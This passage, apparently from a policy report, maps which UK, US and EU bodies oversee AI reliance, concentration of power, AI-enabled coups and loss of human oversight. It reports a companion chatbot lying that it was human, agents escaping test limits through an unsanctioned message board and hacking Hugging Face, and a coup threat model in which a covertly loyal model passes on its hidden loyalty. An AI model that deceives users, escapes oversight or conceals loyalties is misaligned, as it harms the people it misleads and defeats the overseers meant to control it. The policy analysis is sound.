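Education bodies have more direct influence over whether children learn to manage without AI. *Intimate Functionality*, a Tech Policy Press article, reports that the government's product-safety guidance for education warns against systems that imply they have emotions or consciousness, flatter users or keep them using the product for longer. The article argues that these features cause emotional dependence and that general-purpose assistants have them too. The guidance is for products that schools use, so it has little effect on what a pupil does at home.

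Students in England sit most GCSE and A-level exams under supervision and without AI, so a fall in performance from one year to the next could reveal a loss of skill. To detect this, Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, would need to compare performance on the same questions over time, because exam boards adjust grade boundaries. Governments have much less information on adults. The OECD tests adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving in many countries, but only about once a decade.

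In healthcare, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software that companies intend for medical purposes. This covers an AI system for reading scans but generally not a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their symptoms. The General Medical Council checks every five years that doctors are fit to practise. It relies mainly on appraisals, which do not test whether a doctor can still diagnose without AI. The Polish study suggests this would be worth testing in some specialties.

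AISI's Human Influence and Societal Resilience teams study persuasion and overreliance across all these settings. According to AISI, the Human Influence team's 2026 work covered sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), by outside researchers, recommended that AISI also monitor the market for AI companions and support extending the Online Safety Act to all of them.

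### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from keeping users engaged. The FTC could learn a lot about reliance from an inquiry like this, since companies know how long people talk to their products and how often they return.

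The inquiry is a study, not a law-enforcement case, and it does not focus on adults. In February 2026, senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the FTC to look at older people as well. They described a Mr Wongbandue, a stroke survivor whose AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026). Consumer law can deal with that kind of lie, but it is far less useful when a chatbot tells the user it is a machine and the user still prefers it to people.

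Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, expected to publish the findings in 2027, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). He planned to apply the commission's existing powers over deception, unfairness and false advertising, but was in no hurry to sue, saying, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." Studying the market before suing is sensible, though chatbots may have changed considerably by the time he finishes.

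The FTC has moved faster on political bias, proposing a policy in July 2026 under which a company might be deceiving consumers if it distorted its AI system's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. The FTC bases the proposal on consumers' "reasonable expectation that AI systems aim to give truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted in PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). Under this theory, a chatbot that always told the truth could not violate the policy, even if its users became heavily dependent on it.

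State legislatures have concentrated on companion chatbots. MLex reports that by June at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, and that families and vulnerable adults had filed lawsuits across the country, including at least 20 over deaths. New York's law is unusual because its protections for adults go beyond deception and emergencies. It requires companies to remind users of companion chatbots at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The reminder may interrupt a long conversation, but most users already know they are talking to a machine.

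Some critics think legislators have gone too far. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that bans and age checks copied from social media laws could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. The tutoring trials partly support her, because a ban would also have stopped the lessons that worked in Sierra Leone.

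American schools answer mainly to states and local districts, and federal law prevents the Department of Education from controlling what they teach. The department runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which regularly tests samples of pupils across the country. The assessment could detect a decline in what pupils can do unaided, but it could not show whether AI had caused it. In 2025 the Trump administration cut most of the staff of the statistics centre that runs the assessment.

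### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies in a broader range of situations than any other law described here. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they pose to society and reduce those risks. These include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and people's mental well-being, even if nobody has posted anything illegal. Independent auditors check the companies' work, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

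In principle, a company could have to consider whether its users have stopped consulting other sources. Google Search, which shows AI-written summaries above its results, is already subject to these duties. Chatbots are a harder case because the law was written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the law's threshold, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. Even if it does, lawyers could dispute whether the duties cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching.

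The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The bans would clearly apply to a chatbot that pressured a lonely pensioner into handing over her savings, but not to one that gave her accurate answers every day for ten years, even if she came to rely on it.

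The EU has also extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective.

### What each rule requires before anyone can act

| Rule | Trigger | An adult's voluntary reliance on accurate, lawful answers |
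|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content, content harmful to children, or pornography without age checks | Not covered, because the content is lawful |
| US consumer protection law | Deception, or serious harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid | Probably not covered, because the product works as advertised and people can stop using it |
| US state chatbot laws | Usually a child user, a risk of self-harm, or confusion about whether the chatbot is human | Mostly not covered, apart from reminders |
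| EU Digital Services Act | Risks to society from a very large platform or search engine | Possibly covered, if the service falls under the Act |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Manipulation or exploitation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Not covered without manipulation or exploitation |
| EU product liability law | A defect that causes injury or other damage | Not covered, because there is no defect |

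A man of 50 might ask a chatbot about his health, his pension and how to vote. The answers are accurate and save him time and money. After some years he no longer reads a newspaper or asks his doctor questions, and he could not tell if an answer were wrong. His choices were reasonable and nobody has wronged him. The danger appears only if the chatbot becomes less accurate, its owner starts to favour certain views, or the service closes. By then millions of other people may be in the same position.

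Legislators had good reasons for letting regulators intervene only in narrow circumstances. A regulator that could intervene whenever people relied heavily on a lawful product could also intervene against encyclopedias, churches and newspapers.

### Should governments monitor what people rely on?

In their response to the FTC's proposal on bias, the civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that the government is not allowed to decide which AI answers are accurate enough. They say that developers make choices at every stage of training, so there is no neutral version of a model that an official could order them to restore. They add that users have a right to receive information, including information the government thinks is false.

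The groups compare the policy to an agency telling newspaper editors to change their practices or print a permanent disclaimer. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. This is a strong objection to a regulator of truth, whichever party controls it. The groups do accept that the FTC should act against specific false statements that cause commercial harm, and that concentration in the AI industry is a proper subject for competition enforcement.

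The objection is much weaker against measuring reliance, which can be done without an official deciding what anyone should believe. Ofcom counts how many people get news from television, websites or AI tools without ruling on whether the news is true. A researcher could similarly record how often people check an AI's answer, or how well they perform a task when the AI is unavailable.

The distinction is not perfect. Testing whether people notice mistakes requires answers that are known to be wrong. Questions about arithmetic or the dose of a common medicine would be uncontroversial, but questions about immigration or the causes of inflation would soon bring the state back to judging opinions. Governments could also misuse the results, for instance by presenting reliance on a critical source as a public health problem. Collecting people's conversations would increase these risks, but anonymous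 surveys, published methods and a statistics office independent of ministers would reduce them.

It is probably best to let people decide for themselves how much to rely on AI in their private lives. Most people already depend on doctors, accountants and maps without being able to check them.

Governments have a stronger case for intervening in professions they already license. Airline pilots must regularly show in a simulator that they can handle failures, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to give pilots more practice at flying by hand because they relied so much on automation. This is not generally seen as an attack on pilots' freedom of thought. A medical regulator could similarly require endoscopists to do some examinations without AI to maintain their skills, if better studies confirm the Polish result and the practice does not put patients at risk.

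### The five-part test applied to reliance

| Condition | UK: Ofcom | US: Federal Trade Commission | EU: European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Partly: promoting media literacy | No: its duty concerns unfair and deceptive conduct | Partly: supervising how large platforms handle risks to civic discourse and well-being |
| Measurement | Partly: regular surveys of use, but not of what people can do without AI | Partly: a one-off inquiry focused on children | Partly: companies' own yearly assessments, with audits |
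| Power to act | No for lawful reliance by adults | No without deception or unfairness | Partly: fines, but only for services under the Act |
| Staff and money for this risk | Partly: media-literacy staff, with most online safety work on other harms | No dedicated programme for adults | Partly: staff who supervise large platforms |
| Someone who answers for it | Partly: Ofcom's leaders answer to MPs for media literacy | No: Congress can question the chair, but about consumer protection | Partly: a commissioner answers to the European Parliament for the Act |

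The European Commission comes closest to being responsible for this risk, mainly because the Digital Services Act lets it act even when no content is illegal and no customer has been deceived. It would come closer if it designated ChatGPT under the Act and told companies to include reliance in their yearly risk assessments. But the Act protects civic discourse, and would not obviously apply to a radiologist who has become worse at spotting tumours or a student who cannot write an essay. Those cases fall to professional and education bodies, which can test people directly but have little influence over how developers design their models.

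Ofcom could measure people's reliance on AI better without new powers over speech by adding a short experiment to its existing surveys. Some respondents would answer factual questions alone, while others would get help from a chatbot that is occasionally wrong. Researchers would correct the errors afterwards. Repeating the experiment every year with the same kinds of question would show whether people were getting worse at catching mistakes, which surveys of how often they use chatbots cannot show.

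## Who is responsible for AI-driven concentration of power?

Competition authorities in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union are responsible for addressing market power, including in AI. Election and lobbying regulators watch some forms of political influence, but they cannot limit how powerful a company becomes. Control of the state is the hardest case, because the government would have to restrain its own use of AI.

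These are separate kinds of concentration, although one can lead to another:

- **Market power** is control over the supply of AI models, chips or cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet).
- **Political influence** can come from spending money earned from AI, or from owning an AI system that millions of people consult.
- **Control of the state** means that a few people can run the army, police or civil service without many human staff having to cooperate.

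A company could dominate the chip market without trying to influence elections, and a president could automate the police using software from a highly competitive market.

### How concentrated is the AI industry?

The most recent figures are for cloud computing, which many AI developers use to train and run their models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world market, Microsoft Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). European providers had only 15% of the European market in 2024.

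Figures on computing power are older. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing performance in their dataset, up from 40% in 2019. Around 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so these shares are approximate.

Investment is concentrated too. The data company Crunchbase estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together received about 14% of all venture capital invested worldwide in 2025.

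The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The market was therefore concentrated, but OpenAI's share had fallen from about 50% in 2023, so a leader could still lose its position quickly.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the American authorities' 2023 guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Menlo's three largest shares alone give 2,770 (1,600 + 729 + 441). The three largest cloud shares give 1,421, and smaller providers would add to that. A high score makes a merger harder to justify, but it does not make the leading company's position illegal.

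### When can a competition authority act?

Competition law allows a company to win an entire market by making a better product. Authorities can intervene when companies merge or when a dominant company shuts out its rivals. The UK and the EU can also impose special rules on a few very large technology companies.

#### Mergers and deals that resemble them

The legal wording differs, but authorities in all three jurisdictions ask whether a merger would substantially reduce competition. They first have to show that the deal counts as a merger, which is often difficult in AI.

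In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so their partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had studied similar partnerships without having to decide whether they were mergers. FTC staff warned in a report (FTC, 2025) that these partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud provider and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology.

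Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, reached a $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. It licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other executives, but did not buy the company. The US Justice Department, which shares competition enforcement with the FTC, is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Because Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, the department would have to argue that the deal was effectively a merger. Stanciuc thinks the department probably could not force Nvidia to undo it.

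British law may be better suited to such cases. In 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models, is an ordinary acquisition. US Justice Department officials are asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

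#### Shutting out rivals

American authorities must show that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals, rather than through a better product or luck. EU and UK law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by forcing customers to buy two products together.

The most important American ruling so far concerns Google. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some data with rivals. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, which was reasonable if the chatbots prove to be lasting rivals.

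The Justice Department is also investigating Nvidia's wider conduct. Officials are asking whether it offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to a summary of the Reuters report by Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. With such offers, Nvidia would be using its power in one market to gain power in another. The investigation began under President Biden and may never lead to a lawsuit.

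In December 2025 the European Commission opened two cases, one on whether Meta had unfairly kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp and one on whether Google had used publishers' content in its AI services on unfair terms.

#### Special rules for the largest companies

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission set rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under the usual tests, as Kirkwood sets them out, a company must have EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

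Cloud providers had avoided designation because they mostly sell to businesses through large contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. But the Commission can also designate a company after investigating its market position and how hard it is for customers to leave. The Commission designated AWS and Azure this way on 8 December 2026. The companies have six months to comply, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover for failing to do so. Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's rules were written for cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud services.

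The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists virtual assistants and search engines among the types of service it covers, but not AI models, so lawyers could argue over how it applies to a company that sells access to a model. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has signalled more investigations of AI and cloud services, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026).

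In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then set rules for the company's conduct. It designated Google's search services in October 2025, including the AI summaries above search results but not the Gemini assistant. A year later it proposed designating Microsoft's business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA is concerned about barriers to switching, and is examining how Microsoft bundles its products and treats rivals to its AI assistant, Copilot.

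Some of these authorities' other recent work aims to protect consumers and would not reduce concentration. When Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) explained how consumer law applied to it. The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026).

### Why can a company gain political power without breaking competition law?

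Competition authorities mainly assess effects on prices, quality, choice and innovation in a particular market, and political influence is not a market in this sense.

Suppose ten AI companies each have 10% of sales. The market would score only 1,000 on the concentration measure above. If each company gave $50 million to the same campaign group, they could together spend $500 million on an election without giving a competition authority any reason to object. The US Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that companies may generally lobby the government together, even for a law that would harm their competitors.

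Some lawyers think competition law should take political power into account. Senator John Sherman compared monopolists to kings when he argued in 1890 for the Sherman Act, America's first federal competition law. Breaking up a company could reduce both its profits and its influence. But officials who could break up companies for being politically powerful could also use that power against companies that supported the opposition. A narrow economic test makes such abuse harder, so there is a good case for keeping it and controlling political influence through other laws.

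Competition law can also conflict with attempts to make AI safer. In 2026 leading AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow development. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already illegally agreed to slow development (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

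Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The companies' argument deserves more weight, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. But an agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from new competitors. If the government set the limits instead, the companies would not need to negotiate with each other, and anyone who objected could challenge the rules in court.

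#### The five-part test for market power

| Condition | UK: CMA | US: FTC and Justice Department | EU: European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Yes: promoting competition | Yes: enforcing competition law | Yes: enforcing competition law and the Digital Markets Act |
| Measurement | Partly: can demand company data, but publishes no regular figures on AI markets | Partly: the same | Partly: the same |
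| Power to act | Yes: blocking mergers, fines and conduct rules | Partly: must usually persuade a court | Yes: blocking mergers, fines and gatekeeper rules |
| Staff and money for this risk | Partly: a digital markets team that also covers other technology | Partly: staff who cover the whole economy | Partly: teams that also cover other technology |
| Someone who answers for it | Yes: its leaders answer to MPs | Yes: the FTC chair and Attorney General answer to Congress | Yes: the competition commissioner answers to the European Parliament |

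All three jurisdictions therefore come close to having a public body responsible for market power. Pressure from governments that want AI companies to grow may weaken these bodies more than any gap in their legal powers. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK because they wanted the authority to do more for economic growth. When reporters asked the Justice Department about Nvidia, it declined to comment on the case but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Bao notes that President Trump has held Nvidia shares, but that nothing suggests he has been involved in the investigation.

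### Who watches political influence?

#### Influence bought with money

AI companies and their investors have become large political donors in the United States. In August 2025 a group of them, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, opposes politicians who favour strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side. The two sides may partly cancel each other out on regulation, but both make politicians more attentive to AI companies.

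The Federal Election Commission makes such groups disclose their donors and investigates illegal coordination. It cannot cap their independent spending, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that this would violate free speech. The commission needs four members to make most enforcement decisions. It fell below that number in spring 2025 and was still below it at the end of the year.

British law limits what parties and other campaigners may spend before a general election, so a £100 million campaign would be illegal. The Electoral Commission enforces the limits, but its maximum fine was only £20,000 in 2025, when ministers proposed raising it to £500,000. Lobbying is less transparent because the UK's statutory register covers consultants who lobby ministers or senior officials for clients, but not companies' own employees, who do much of the lobbying for large technology companies.

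In the EU, national authorities regulate election spending. Lobbyists usually have to join the EU's Transparency Register and declare their spending before they can meet senior Commission officials. Since October 2025, EU law has required political adverts to carry a label showing who paid for them. None of these rules limits how much an AI company can spend on lobbying in Brussels.

#### Influence through the system itself

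The owner of a popular chatbot can affect public debate without buying adverts. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and afterwards began publishing them.

People noticed this change because it was so clumsy. It would be much harder to detect a change that made a chatbot describe one party's policies slightly more favourably. Election regulators mostly have no power over such a change, because their rules are mainly about money and changing a chatbot's instructions costs almost nothing.

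Newspaper owners have always had influence of this kind, and democracies generally let them use it. However, critics can point to a newspaper's bias because everyone who buys it sees the same front page, whereas a chatbot gives each user a different answer in private. Publishing the chatbot's instructions would help, but an owner could also build a preference into the model during training, where outsiders would not see it. Researchers could look for such preferences by regularly asking the main chatbots the same political questions and publishing how the answers change.

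#### The five-part test for political influence

| Condition | UK: Electoral Commission | US: Federal Election Commission | EU: national election authorities and the European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Partly: election finance | Partly: election finance | Partly: election finance, political adverts and risks from very large platforms |
| Measurement | Partly: declared spending and donations, but not chatbots' answers | Partly: the same | Partly: the same, plus platforms' risk assessments |
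| Power to act | Partly: enforcing spending limits, with small fines | Partly: enforcing disclosure, with no cap on independent spending | Partly: varies by country, plus fines for platforms |
| Staff and money for this risk | No dedicated programme | No dedicated programme | Partly: staff who supervise large platforms |
| Someone who answers for it | Partly: it answers to Parliament for elections | Partly: commissioners answer to Congress for campaign finance | Partly: split between countries and the Commission |

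Legislatures could fill many of these gaps by changing the law. But their members need money to get elected, and may be reluctant to offend an industry that can fund their opponents.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson, who doubted that humans would gradually lose power to aligned AI, discusses the argument at length in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

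The argument runs as follows:

1. People who want to seize power, and keep it, have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days.
2. AI could eventually do the work of those others. It could watch opponents, plan operations, break into computer networks, run government offices and control armed drones.
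3. An AI system refuses an order only if its developers have trained it to refuse and nobody has undone that training. A leader can also run as many copies as there are computers for.
4. A coup would then need far fewer willing people, so fewer people would have the chance to stop it.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 people (0.99 to the power of 1,000) and about 82% with 20 people. Real conspirators influence each other, so these odds are not realistic, but they illustrate how replacing staff with AI could remove a safeguard that no constitution mentions.

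The paper describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. First, a head of state could openly order the army to use AI systems that obey him personally. Second, an executive or engineer at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him while it appears to behave normally. The government might then install that model in the armed forces, and if it helped build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty. Third, a few people could have sole access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan a coup before others caught up.

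A coup is a deliberate act, so it counts as misuse. The structural part of the risk is the declining need for human cooperation. A government could automate its tax office, border controls and police intelligence for sensible reasons. A later leader could then inherit a state in which few people could refuse an order.

#### Objections

AI cannot yet replace an army, and armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so a purely military coup is a more distant danger. But a leader could gain a lot by automating office work alone. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, plus a larger number of informers, to watch a population of 16 million. A future government could use AI to read people's messages instead of relying on so many staff and informers.

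Opponents of a coup would also have AI. Journalists, courts, opposition parties and rival companies could use it to uncover a plot or organise resistance. This objection is strong if everyone has similar systems, but weaker if one company or ministry is well ahead or if the plotters control the computers everyone else relies on.

The plotters might also lose control of the AI. Anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with weapons and the machinery of government, and could not easily use people to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself, which would leave the public no better off. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead anyway.

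The remedies also have problems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to test for hidden loyalties, and to avoid giving any small group sole access to the most capable systems. Wider access would make it harder for one group to dominate, but would also give more people the chance to misuse a dangerous system. And a model that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful. Soldiers have to make the same judgment, but they will not all get it wrong at once, as thousands of copies of a model might.

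The argument that AI makes concentration of power more likely is persuasive, but it is much less certain how large the risk is or when it would arise. AI would only have to be good enough to replace the people whose refusal would matter, not better than people at everything.

### Who watches the state?

#### Armed forces, police and intelligence agencies

In the United States, Congress approves military spending and can attach conditions to it. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so its leaders could change it without asking Congress.

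Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. That September a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

For a time, one of the more visible limits on military AI came from a private contract. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. It would be better for a legislature to set such limits, because voters do not choose a company's leaders and the government can look for another supplier.

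In the UK, senior judges working under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. This is a real check on the minister, but a judge considering one warrant is not in a position to notice that an agency now needs 50 analysts instead of 5,000.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' work more broadly. In 2025 it complained that the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, controlled its staff and budget. The AI Security Institute has also moved to the Cabinet Office, so it would face a similar conflict if ministers asked it to study the government's own use of AI.

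Police forces mostly buy their own technology, and England and Wales have 43 territorial forces. Buying separately makes purchases hard to follow but also stops one person from controlling every system. Some American cities, including Oakland and Seattle, require elected councillors to approve new surveillance technology before the police can use it, which gives the public a chance to object.

The EU's AI Act restricts some police uses of AI, such as live facial recognition in public places. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems that matter most in a coup.

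#### A government monitoring itself

A government asked to measure its own accumulation of power has a conflict of interest. It can define the measure so that nothing looks wrong, classify the results, cut the monitor's budget or dismiss the person in charge. The conflict matters even when officials are honest, because most leaders believe they can be trusted with more power than their opponents.

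Democracies reduce this problem by giving the job to people the government cannot easily remove. The head of the UK's National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons, and ministers cannot dismiss him. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, serves a single 15-year term. An opposition MP chairs the Commons committee that examines public spending. But the governing party usually has a majority in the House of Commons, and often in Congress, so legislatures can be slow to confront their own leaders.

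The EU can monitor its member states from outside, which makes it more independent of them. In December 2022 it froze €6.3 billion of funds for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the rule of law. Its power over a country depends on how much that country needs the money, and it has no equivalent power over the UK or the United States.

#### The five-part test for control of the state

| Condition | UK: Parliament, judges and auditors | US: Congress, courts and inspectors general | EU: European Commission and Court of Justice |
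|---|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Partly: holding the government to the law, with no specific duty on AI | Partly: the same | Partly: protecting the rule of law, but not controlling national armed forces |
| Measurement | No: nobody regularly measures how far AI has replaced people who could refuse orders | No: the same | No: the same |
| Power to act | Yes: passing laws, refusing money and ruling actions unlawful | Yes: the same, plus impeachment | Partly: court cases and withholding EU funds |
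| Staff and money for this risk | No dedicated programme | No dedicated programme | No dedicated programme |
| Someone who answers for it | Partly: ministers answer to Parliament, but for their own conduct | Partly: the president answers to Congress and voters | Partly: national governments answer at home |

Making a single body responsible would be a poor solution, because a body strong enough to stop a government from misusing the army would itself be worth capturing. This is why constitutions divide the job among legislatures, courts and auditors. But none of them can act on a concentration of power they do not know about, so the lack of measurement is the most urgent gap to fill.

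An auditor who answers to the legislature could start by asking how many people would have to cooperate to carry out an unlawful order using each important government AI system. The auditor could also ask who can change the system's instructions, whether anyone outside the chain of command sees a record of the changes, and whether staff could still do the work if they switched the system off. Detailed answers about the armed forces and intelligence agencies might have to stay secret, but a committee that includes opposition members could read them. If the number of people needed to carry out an unlawful order fell from several thousand to a few dozen, the committee would know before anyone tried to exploit the change.

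## Who is responsible for the gradual loss of human oversight?

No public body in the United Kingdom, the United States or the European Union is responsible for the total amount of decision-making that people have handed over to AI. Several laws require human oversight, but they apply to one system or one decision at a time. In 2026 governments paid far more attention to acute loss of control than to gradual loss, and the UK began to decide who would deal with acute cases.

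### Acute loss of control is gaining owners

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and then hacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

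In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government committed on 12 October to exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes would address "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Officials would also work out how organisations could identify and report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are planning how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

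AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), then warned on 29 November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they believed this but remained highly uncertain. The next day, the Prime Minister read MPs this warning and one other passage from the letter (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The second passage describes how AI companies are using AI to build their next models, which could end in "recursive self-improvement", where AI develops more capable AI without any human involvement. The letter also warns that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

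These passages are about how fast AI is advancing and whether people can keep control of it, not about its use in courts, hospitals or benefits offices. But according to the summary in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, the letter also contains evidence that oversight is weakening inside the AI companies. OpenAI reports that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development while people supervise, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform.

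Human control can weaken even if no agent escapes. An OpenAI researcher has nearly 12 times as much work by agents to check as in January, but the same number of hours to check it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It adds that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models shapes the next one more.

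On 30 November Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He proposed four international "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Independent checks may be hard to obtain. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

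A senior politician is therefore accountable for acute loss of control, a technical institute studies it, and a bill may introduce reporting duties. But no public body has full responsibility for it yet, because AISI still cannot make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

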